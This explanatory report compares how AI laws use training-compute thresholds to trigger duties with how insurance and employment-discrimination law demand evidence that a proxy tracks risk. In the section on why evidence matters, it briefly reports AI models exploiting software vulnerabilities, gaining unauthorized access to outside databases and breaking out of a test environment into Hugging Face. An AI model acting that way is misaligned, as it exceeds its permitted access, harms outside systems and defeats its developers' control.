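# What evidence should a risk indicator meet before it triggers legal obligations for AI developers?

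## How AI laws use measurable indicators to impose duties

Several governments now regulate the developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they usually decide which developers to cover by measuring training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). When that number exceeds a threshold set in the statute, the developer takes on new legal duties. Legislators use training compute because they cannot directly measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, attack a computer network or escape its developer's control.

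Suppose a company with yearly revenues of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe and the United States. The model exceeds the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the company must also evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, and guard against theft and misuse.

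California's law on advanced AI does not yet cover this model, because its threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the company has used 36 percent of that. Now suppose the company uses another 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning (further training in which the model earns rewards for good outputs). California counts later training together with the original run, so the total comes to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and the Californian duties begin too. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous for these duties to begin, and testing for danger is one of them.

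### The four parts of a trigger

A rule of this kind is a trigger, and it has four parts: a target risk, an indicator, a cut-off and a duty.

The target risk is the harm or dangerous property that legislators want to address. The AI Act calls this systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) defines it as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's SB 53 has a narrower target, which it calls catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a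 model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

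The indicator, which many writers call a proxy, is the quantity that officials measure in place of the target risk. California law applies it in one step by defining any general-purpose model above the compute threshold as a "frontier model." European law uses two steps. High compute creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model with such capabilities is classified as carrying systemic risk. Each step rests on an empirical claim that could be tested.

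The cut-off is the value at which the duty begins, and the duty is whatever the developer must then do. Keeping all four parts separate is useful because people who disagree about a trigger are often disagreeing about different parts of it. One critic may accept compute as an indicator but think 10^25 is far too low. Another may accept the number but object that the duties are too heavy given what anyone can infer from it. These complaints need different evidence: data on models for the indicator, an estimate of how harmful each kind of mistake is for the cut-off, and some account of burden and benefit for the duty.

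Besides compute, capability evaluations and benchmarks could also serve as indicators. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks measure general ability in fields such as mathematics or programming, but some measure dangerous skills and so serve as capability evaluations.

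### Four statutes and their numbers

*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission with the amendments in force since 27 July 2026, sets the AI Act's compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of cumulative training compute. Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a provider to take a model off the market, as the journalist Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office sent its first formal requests for information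 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California followed when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law adds a revenue test to the compute threshold. A developer that meets both is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties. To meet the revenue test, the developer and its affiliates must together have had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

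New York and Illinois have since enacted the same two numerical thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the original article entirely, so older summaries of the act are unreliable (New York State Senate, bill text). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, enacted text), on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits.

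| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
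| Duties above the compute line | Notify the Commission; evaluate and attack-test the model; mitigate risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same report on release; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Same report on release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Further duties above the revenue line | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risk assessments, including for internal use | As California, plus a disclosure filing every two years | As California, plus a yearly filing and a yearly independent audit |
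| Sanctions | Fines; orders to correct or withdraw a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In all three, any developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but the civil penalties in the last row apply only to developers that are also above the revenue threshold. An investor-funded start-up with little revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would owe a transparency report and incident reports, but the attorney general could not use these penalty provisions against it.

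The state laws in California and New York also apply before training ends. They cover a developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, so the developer needs to estimate its compute in advance.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor rescinded, had earlier used the same compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The vetoed SB 1047 instead set a threshold of $100 million spent on training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in its sample required developers to evaluate their models.

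Compute determines whether the state laws apply, but the duties they impose also depend on other indicators. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds and the tests behind them. If the developer fails to comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A company's choice of capability evaluation can therefore acquire legal force even though no legislator has reviewed the test.

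### Why a law needs a line, and where it can draw one

As far as anyone knows, a model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations is about as dangerous as one trained with slightly more. The best-known defence of setting a threshold anyway comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives entities above that value more scrutiny than the rest. They call thresholds "imperfect but necessary", conceding that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp boundary, and that a threshold has to rest on what people can measure even where nobody can fully measure the risk itself.

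AI laws need measurable indicators because some developers should carry heavier obligations than others, and a statute must identify those developers in a way that lets them tell whether they are covered. Other fields of law often use numerical thresholds for this purpose. The Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets as "systemically important" institutions, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Such thresholds produce two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches developers or models that do not pose the target risk, and under-inclusive when it misses some that do.

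Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI into four families, according to what the regulator measures.

Developer-level thresholds concern the company, for example its number of employees. Federal workplace-safety rules use such a threshold to partly exempt employers of ten people or fewer from keeping injury logs. Cost-level thresholds concern the money, data, energy or computation used to make the model. The closest parallel in the report is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. Model-level thresholds concern the finished product. One example would be a score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. Similarly, American law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and relies on laboratory tests to enforce the limit. Impact-level thresholds concern what happens after release,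 such as how many people use the model. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

On this scheme, training compute is a cost-level measure and the $500 million test is a developer-level one, so the three state laws combine two families of measure. The AI Act uses a cost-level measure by default, but the Commission can consider other kinds when it designates a model. It can look at the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size of the data set, the cost, time or energy of training, results on benchmarks and evaluations, and the model's reach, with 10,000 registered business users as one marker of reach.

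The family of indicator a law uses limits the duties it can impose, mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can run a capability evaluation only once a model exists, and it learns the number of users only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way is therefore hard to tie to a user count, because training is over by the time the count is known. Bommasani and colleagues add two practical considerations: whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and whether an outsider can verify it. To show why verification matters, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was "widespread null compliance", meaning there was almost no sign that anyone was complying.

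They generally advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, a measure of company size makes sense, and if they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, they should use tests of that skill. In practice, legislators have often used compute as a proxy for several things at once, including general capability, potential for misuse and harm after release. Whether compute tracks any of these is an empirical question.

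### Why the evidence matters more than it did

Legislators fixed these numbers before they had much data. The EU enacted its 10^25 compute threshold in 2024. Some of the supporting research came more than a year later, in October 2025, when the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on how the Act treats these models. The reports cover compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and reach, among other subjects (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

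Politics shaped the numbers in California's SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in its analysis that the bill's sponsors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. Such bargaining is a proper part of legislating, but a figure reached that way carries no information about risk. New York and Illinois have now written the $500 million figure into their own laws.

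The legislature also acknowledged the threshold's limits, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Wrongly classifying a model or developer now matters more than it did when the result was an extra page on a company's website. California's law is mainly about disclosure. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current filing and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028, two years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have begun. In Europe, a regulator can now fine the provider of a model above the threshold.

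The risks these laws target have become less hypothetical, which makes missing a dangerous model more harmful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In the most prominent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report that incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. They think SB 53 partly resolves this dilemma, because its disclosure duties produce some of the evidence that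 later rules will need.

Neither the AI Act nor California's law specifies how good the evidence for an indicator has to be. The closest the AI Act comes is a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of a rule. It states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The recital does not specify how strong the prediction must be, what data should support it, or who decides. In California, the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions in light of technological developments and the scientific literature. The statute lists five things the department must take into account: similar thresholds in other laws, the views of stakeholders, how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and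 whether outsiders can verify it. The list does not include whether models above the threshold are more likely to cause a catastrophe than models below it.

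## How insurers must show that a rating factor tracks losses

Insurance law has dealt with stand-in measures for much longer than AI law has. A motor insurer cannot observe how likely a particular driver is to crash next year, so it sets premiums by things it can observe, such as the driver's age, postcode or credit score. Actuaries, who work out insurance prices, call these rating factors or risk characteristics. A rating factor sorts drivers into classes, some with higher premiums, roughly as training compute in an AI statute sorts developers into classes, some with heavier obligations. Most drivers in a higher-premium class will not crash that year, so the insurer has to justify the price by showing that the class as a whole costs more to insure.

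Insurers also have a commercial reason to choose rating factors that track losses. In the nineteenth century, assessment societies sold life insurance at rates that did not depend on age. This undercharged older people and overcharged younger ones, who had reason to stay away, and the societies failed. Actuaries call this problem adverse selection. A legislature gets no comparable financial warning when it chooses a poor indicator, which is one reason to ask it for evidence in advance.

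### The legal rule and the professional standard

Most American states require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, a standard that spread after Congress left insurance regulation to the states in 1945. Under New Mexico's statute (PocketLaw, *Section 59A-17-6*), a rate is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, even with the investment income it brings in. In a market without competition, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit for the risk involved.

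Tennessee's insurance statute (PocketLaw's *Section 56-5-103*) defines unfair discrimination more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Prices are unfairly discriminatory if, after allowing for practical limitations, the differences between them fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses. An insurer may therefore charge two groups different prices if their expected costs differ, and charging them the same price could be unfair.

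These definitions do not specify how an insurer should show that expected costs differ. The actuarial profession has provided much of that guidance, and its main American text on the subject is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005). Such professional standards can acquire legal weight. For example, the American Academy of Actuaries has pointed to state laws that bar insurers from considering an applicant's travel destinations unless doing so is "actuarially justified".

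Under Standard No. 12, actuaries should select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. They demonstrate the relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated experience varies with the characteristic. They may use statistical analysis, clinical experience or expert opinion, and sometimes they don't need a specific demonstration. The standard's example is that actuaries can conclude without a study that people with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are riskier drivers.

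Actuaries do not have to prove cause and effect. An insurer can use credit scores without explaining why people who miss payments also make more claims. This makes the standard much easier to meet, and it suits a business that mainly needs next year's prices to be roughly right. But an insurer that does not know why a factor tracks losses has little basis for predicting when it will stop doing so. Standard No. 12 partly addresses this problem. Under it, actuaries who review a classification system should evaluate new experience and decide whether the system needs to change.

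The characteristic should also be objective, meaning based on facts that are easy to verify and hard to manipulate. "Vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is objective in this sense, unlike "blindness." Even a characteristic backed by excellent data can be a poor rating factor if applicants would learn to misreport it.

A proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, would go slightly further by requiring actuaries to have a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary, though they would still not have to show causation. Comments closed in May 2024. The proposal was still listed among the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* in 2026, so the 2005 text still applies.

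### From loss records to a price difference

Suppose a motor insurer wants to charge more to drivers with low credit scores. It begins by sorting its past records into classes and counting the claims in each. To compare classes of different sizes, it divides by car-years, where one car-year is one car insured for one year. Suppose the records look like this:

| Class | Car-years | Claims | Claims per 100 car-years |
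|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers, good score | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4.0 |
| Older drivers, low score | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Young drivers, good score | 10,000 | 800 | 8.0 |
| Young drivers, low score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| All good scores | 90,000 | 4,000 | 4.4 |
| All low scores | 30,000 | 2,000 | 6.7 |

In the last two rows, drivers with low credit scores make 50 percent more claims than other drivers, but half of that difference is due to age. Young drivers crash more whatever their score, and they account for a third of the car-years in the low-score group but only a ninth in the other. Within each age group, drivers with low scores make 25 percent more claims.

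If the insurer calculated both its age and credit surcharges from uncorrected totals, it would charge young drivers with low credit scores twice for being young. They would pay about 3.2 times as much as older drivers with good scores, although the records support a ratio of only 2.5. Standard No. 12 therefore tells actuaries to consider how risk characteristics depend on one another and to adjust for this where it matters. In practice, they usually fit statistical models that estimate the effects of all the factors together, for both the number and size of claims.

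The correction matters for any indicator because an indicator's usefulness depends on how much it adds to what the decision-maker already measures. In this example, credit score still predicts losses after the correction, but only half as strongly as the simple comparison suggested.

### How much weight the data deserve

A class with few claims can look cheap or expensive by chance. For about a century, actuaries have handled this with credibility theory, a set of methods for deciding how far to trust a limited body of data. They do not simply accept or reject what a small class seems to show. They blend it with the rate they would have used without it:

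new rate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1. The prior rate might be the current rate for the class or the average across all classes.

Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, describes the most widely used way of setting Z, called limited fluctuation. Data usually receive full weight when there is a 90 percent probability that the observed rate lies within 5 percent of the true one. To turn this into a number of claims, actuaries assume that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a class with n expected claims has a standard deviation of √n. If n is large, the count falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90 percent of the time. Full credibility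 therefore requires 1.645 × √n to equal 0.05 × n, which gives

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

With fewer claims than that, the weight is

Z = √(n / 1,082).

The table applies the formula to a class in which claims run 40 percent above the prior rate.

| Claims observed | Z | Resulting price increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None (no data to apply) |
| 120 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 270 | 0.50 | 20% |
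| 1,082 or more | 1 | 40% |

The square root keeps chance from moving prices by more than the actuary will tolerate. With 120 claims, the observed rate has a 90 percent chance of being within about 15 percent of the true rate. Multiplying that 15 percent by a weight of 0.33 gives 5 percent, the same fluctuation the insurer accepts from a class with 1,082 claims. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook, proves the general result.

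Z determines how far to move the price, not how likely it is that a factor is relevant. In the class with 120 claims, the prior rate would have predicted about 86. The difference is 3.7 standard deviations, so the class almost certainly does cost more. Z is still only 0.33 because 120 claims are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely. Someone judging an indicator needs to know both whether a relationship exists and how strong it is, and modest data may establish the first long before the second.

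The number 1,082 also depends on the chosen probability and margin of error. An actuary who wanted a 98 percent probability of being within 1 percent would need about 54,000 claims. More claims are also needed when their sizes vary. If their standard deviation is twice their average, full credibility for total losses takes about 5,400 claims. The limited fluctuation method assumes that the prior rate is fully reliable, but Atkinson notes that an industry average can make the estimate worse if it comes from insurers with different customers and different ways of selecting them.

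With no claims, Z is zero and the price depends entirely on the prior rate. This would be the case for AI catastrophes, which have left no loss record. The formula cannot show whether the prior rate is accurate. American tax rules for pension plans are stricter about sparse data. A plan with fewer than 100 deaths must use the standard mortality table unchanged, although the formula would give 99 deaths a weight of 0.30.

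A more complex approach, called greatest accuracy or Bühlmann credibility, sets Z equal to n / (n + K), where K is the ratio of the random variation within classes to the real variation between them. When the real differences between classes are large, K is small, and even a little data gets substantial weight. Atkinson considers this method better grounded in theory but finds that fewer actuaries use it.

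### What discrimination statutes accept when data are missing

Discrimination law adds a second test when the rating factor is a protected characteristic such as disability or age. The UK Equality Act 2010 lets an insurer treat a disabled person less favourably if the treatment is reasonable and the insurer relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source it is reasonable to rely on. The act has a similar relevance requirement for financial firms that consider age when they assess risk. Earlier British rules with almost the same wording gave actuarial data, statistical data and medical reports as examples of such information, without ranking them.

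Section 46 of Australia's Disability Discrimination Act ranks the grounds on which an insurer may discriminate. An insurer may do so if it bases its decision on actuarial or statistical data on which it is reasonable to rely, and if the decision is reasonable given the data and other relevant factors. If no such data are available and the insurer cannot reasonably obtain any, it may base the decision on the other relevant factors alone. Guidelines from the Australian Human Rights Commission list medical opinion, actuarial advice, information about the individual and commercial judgment among these factors.

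The Federal Court of Australia's *QBE Travel Insurance v Bassanelli* (2004) shows how demanding this fallback can be. Denice Bassanelli, who had breast cancer that had spread, applied for six days of travel insurance for a trip to Japan. She didn't expect it to cover her cancer, but QBE refused to sell her any policy, even for lost property.

Justice Mansfield held that the insurer had to prove that it came within the exemption, partly because it was likely to hold the relevant facts. He also said that if usable data exist, or the insurer could reasonably get them, it must justify its decision by those data and cannot use the fallback instead, even if the data are unhelpful. This part of the judgment did not decide the outcome, since both sides had argued only the fallback, but it is the clearest statement of how the section works.

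QBE's fallback argument also failed. A former manager recalled about 50 claims in 20 years where it was hard to tell whether an existing illness had caused the loss. QBE received at least 30,000 claims a year, so these made up about 0.008 percent of the total. The company did not show how many of them involved breast cancer, how many it had paid or what they had cost. It also had not asked Bassanelli's doctors for more information. Mansfield called its decision-making "too formulaic" and upheld damages of $5,000.

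The fallback let QBE use more kinds of evidence, but the company still needed evidence about the people it was refusing. General expertise and two or three alarming cases were not enough. *Lawful discrimination*, a guide from the disability advocacy organization DARU, reports that a tribunal in the state of Victoria reached a similar result when an insurer could not supply acceptable data for an exclusion clause.

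In *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court considered a young, unmarried man's complaint that he paid more for car insurance than drivers who were female, older or married. The insurer had statistics showing that drivers like him cost more, but it lacked data on alternatives, such as factors tied more closely to how a person drives.

The majority held that a discriminatory rating practice is reasonable if it follows a sound and accepted insurance practice and there is no practical alternative. It ruled for the insurer because in 1983, when the dispute arose, the industry had not yet collected the statistics needed to make another system workable. But the majority also warned that insurers could not rely on the lack of statistics forever and should work towards factors that did not discriminate. Justice McLachlin dissented, arguing that the insurer had to prove that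 no reasonable alternative existed and that a lack of data did not excuse it from doing so.

The dissent identifies a weakness in the majority's test. If the current factor is allowed because better data are missing, the organizations best placed to collect that data have little reason to do so. The majority's warning helps only if someone later checks whether they have collected it.

### Accurate statistics that courts still refused

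A factor can pass every statistical test and still be unlawful. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer required women to pay 14.84 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more. The US Supreme Court accepted that generalization as true but ruled against the employer.

The ruling rested on the wording of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination against any individual because of sex. Many women do not live as long as the average man, and they would have paid the higher contribution throughout their careers without receiving the longer pension that supposedly justified it. The ruling concerned employers and did not prohibit insurers from charging men and women different prices for policies sold to the public.

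The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women in new contracts, but it let member states keep differences indefinitely where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012, regardless of the quality of the actuarial data, because an indefinite exception contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment.

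After the judgment, insurers could still use some factors that correlate with sex. For example, European Commission guidelines issued later in 2011 allowed them to charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

These rulings do not apply directly to AI developers, who have no protected characteristic to invoke against a compute threshold. But the rulings show that a factor can be accurate and still be impermissible. The Los Angeles pension scheme would have failed even with better data, because the objection was to making individuals bear a cost based on a group average. A small developer with a harmless model could make the same kind of complaint about a threshold that is accurate on average.

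### External data and algorithms

Insurers can now buy data on shopping, social media use, court records and driving behaviour, and feed them into models with many variables. Such data make it easier to find correlations with losses, but also to reproduce the effect of race or another protected characteristic without naming it. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a body of state lawmakers that drafts model laws, addresses this problem in its *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), which classes proxy discrimination as unfair discrimination in all kinds of insurance.

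Colorado has the most developed rules. A 2021 statute, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using external data and models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It goes beyond the traditional test, because a factor can be unlawful if it correlates with membership in a protected group and produces a disproportionately bad result for that group, beyond what the factor's reasonable correlation with losses and costs explains. An insurer must therefore show that the factor's predictive value accounts for the disparity, and a correlation with losses alone may not be enough.

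The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to keep an inventory of their external data and models, monitor whether model performance drifts, and have processes to ensure that the data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose. Insurers remain responsible when an outside vendor supplies the data or the model. The regulation has covered life insurers since 2023 and now also covers private car insurers and health plans, which had to have their full governance frameworks available by 1 July 2026.

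The regulation also requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, which must use the regulator's methods, but the regulator has not yet set any. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, on life insurance, would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity and then test approval decisions, premiums and individual variables. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, insurers may leave the description of their tests out of their annual reports until the state adopts a testing rule. Like the AI Act's recital on "strong predictors", Colorado's regulation therefore calls for validation without an agreed test of validity.

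New York's Department of Financial Services gave more specific guidance on existing law in Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. Under the letter, an insurer should be able to show a clear, empirical, statistically significant and rational relationship between an external variable and the risk. If the variable has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative. These requirements are stricter than those of the current Standard No. 12, under which a correlation can suffice and expert opinion can help establish it.

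Regulators are also moving from initial approval towards ongoing checks. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that Connecticut wants insurers to keep testing their AI systems in use and to have ways to halt unauthorized actions. The proposal is not yet law.

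## How discrimination law tests a hiring criterion that excludes too many people

American insurers may use a rating factor because it correlates with losses, even if nobody can explain the correlation. American employers face a stricter test when a hiring requirement screens out one race, sex or other protected group much more than another. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, the employer may then have to prove that the requirement relates to the job, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which is deliberate.

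A hiring test is also a proxy, because the employer cannot observe in advance who will do the job well. Like the insurance and pension rulings, Title VII gives AI developers no direct way to challenge a compute threshold. (American courts do sometimes examine a legislature's own statistics, as in *Craig v. Boren*, which concerned different minimum ages for men and women buying low-alcohol beer.) But drafters can still borrow Title VII's method for deciding who must justify a criterion and what counts as a justification.

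### Three stages, and who must prove what

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on standardized tests for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The company argued that the requirements would generally improve its workforce, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it had not shown that either one related to job performance.

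In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill preparing for trial hired an industrial psychologist, who found that scores on its hiring tests correlated with supervisors' ratings in several groups of jobs. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because it concentrated on workers near the top of the promotion ladder. High scores among the best experienced workers do not show that a beginner needs a high score to do an entry-level job. The same problem arises when researchers validate an indicator on one population and officials apply it to another.

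The Court made these claims easier for employers to defend against in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). An employer had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the claimant had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of the doctrine, sets out the three stages of a claim under the 1991 act.

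| Stage | Who has the burden | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Claimant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin |
| Business necessity | Employer | The practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" |
| Alternative | Claimant | Another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it |

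The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears it then loses. Under *Wards Cove*, an employer could keep a hiring test supported only by an inconclusive study, but since 1991 the employer should lose if the claimant has shown a disparate impact. Evidence about AI risk is often inconclusive too, so drafters may settle many disputes in advance when they choose who bears the burden.

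Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". According to the Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), supporters of a strict test and of a lenient one both claimed victory when the act passed.

### The four-fifths rule

The first stage requires a way to decide how large a difference must be to count. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, officials divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

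Suppose an employer hires 60 percent of the men who apply and 42 percent of the women. The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to hire 48 percent of the women.

The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. The last column below gives the approximate probability of a gap at least this large if men and women were equally likely to be hired.

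| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 21 (42%) | 0.70 | 7% |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 42 (42%) | 0.70 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 540 (54%) | 0.90 | 0.7% |

The employer in the first row fails the four-fifths rule even though chance could plausibly explain its gap, while the employer in the last row passes even though chance almost certainly doesn't explain its gap. The Guidelines let officials discount a low ratio that rests on few people, and act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a conclusion.

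The result also depends on whether one compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. An employer that accepts 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women passes with an acceptance ratio of 0.84, although it rejects women at four times the rate of men.

The four-fifths rule is itself a crude trigger, but its consequence is mild. A ratio below 0.80 leads officials to ask for evidence that the test is valid. It does not make the test unlawful, and an employer with good evidence can keep using it.

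### Three kinds of validation

An employer validates a hiring test by showing that the test measures something the job requires. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for this. For example, a city might hire emergency dispatchers with a test in which applicants listen to recorded calls and type each caller's location and problem.

A test has **criterion-related validity** if its scores predict how well people do the job. The city could test 100 applicants for dispatcher jobs, hire them all regardless of their scores, and compare the scores with their error rates on real calls six months later. The Guidelines' *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies* generally call for a relationship that is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If scores and performance were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty.

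With enough people in the study, even a nearly useless test can meet this requirement. A correlation coefficient measures the strength of a linear relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. To be significant, the correlation must be at least about 0.36 with 30 dispatchers, about 0.20 with 100, and about 0.06 with 1,000. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so a test studied on 1,000 dispatchers could pass while accounting for only 0.4 percent of that variation.

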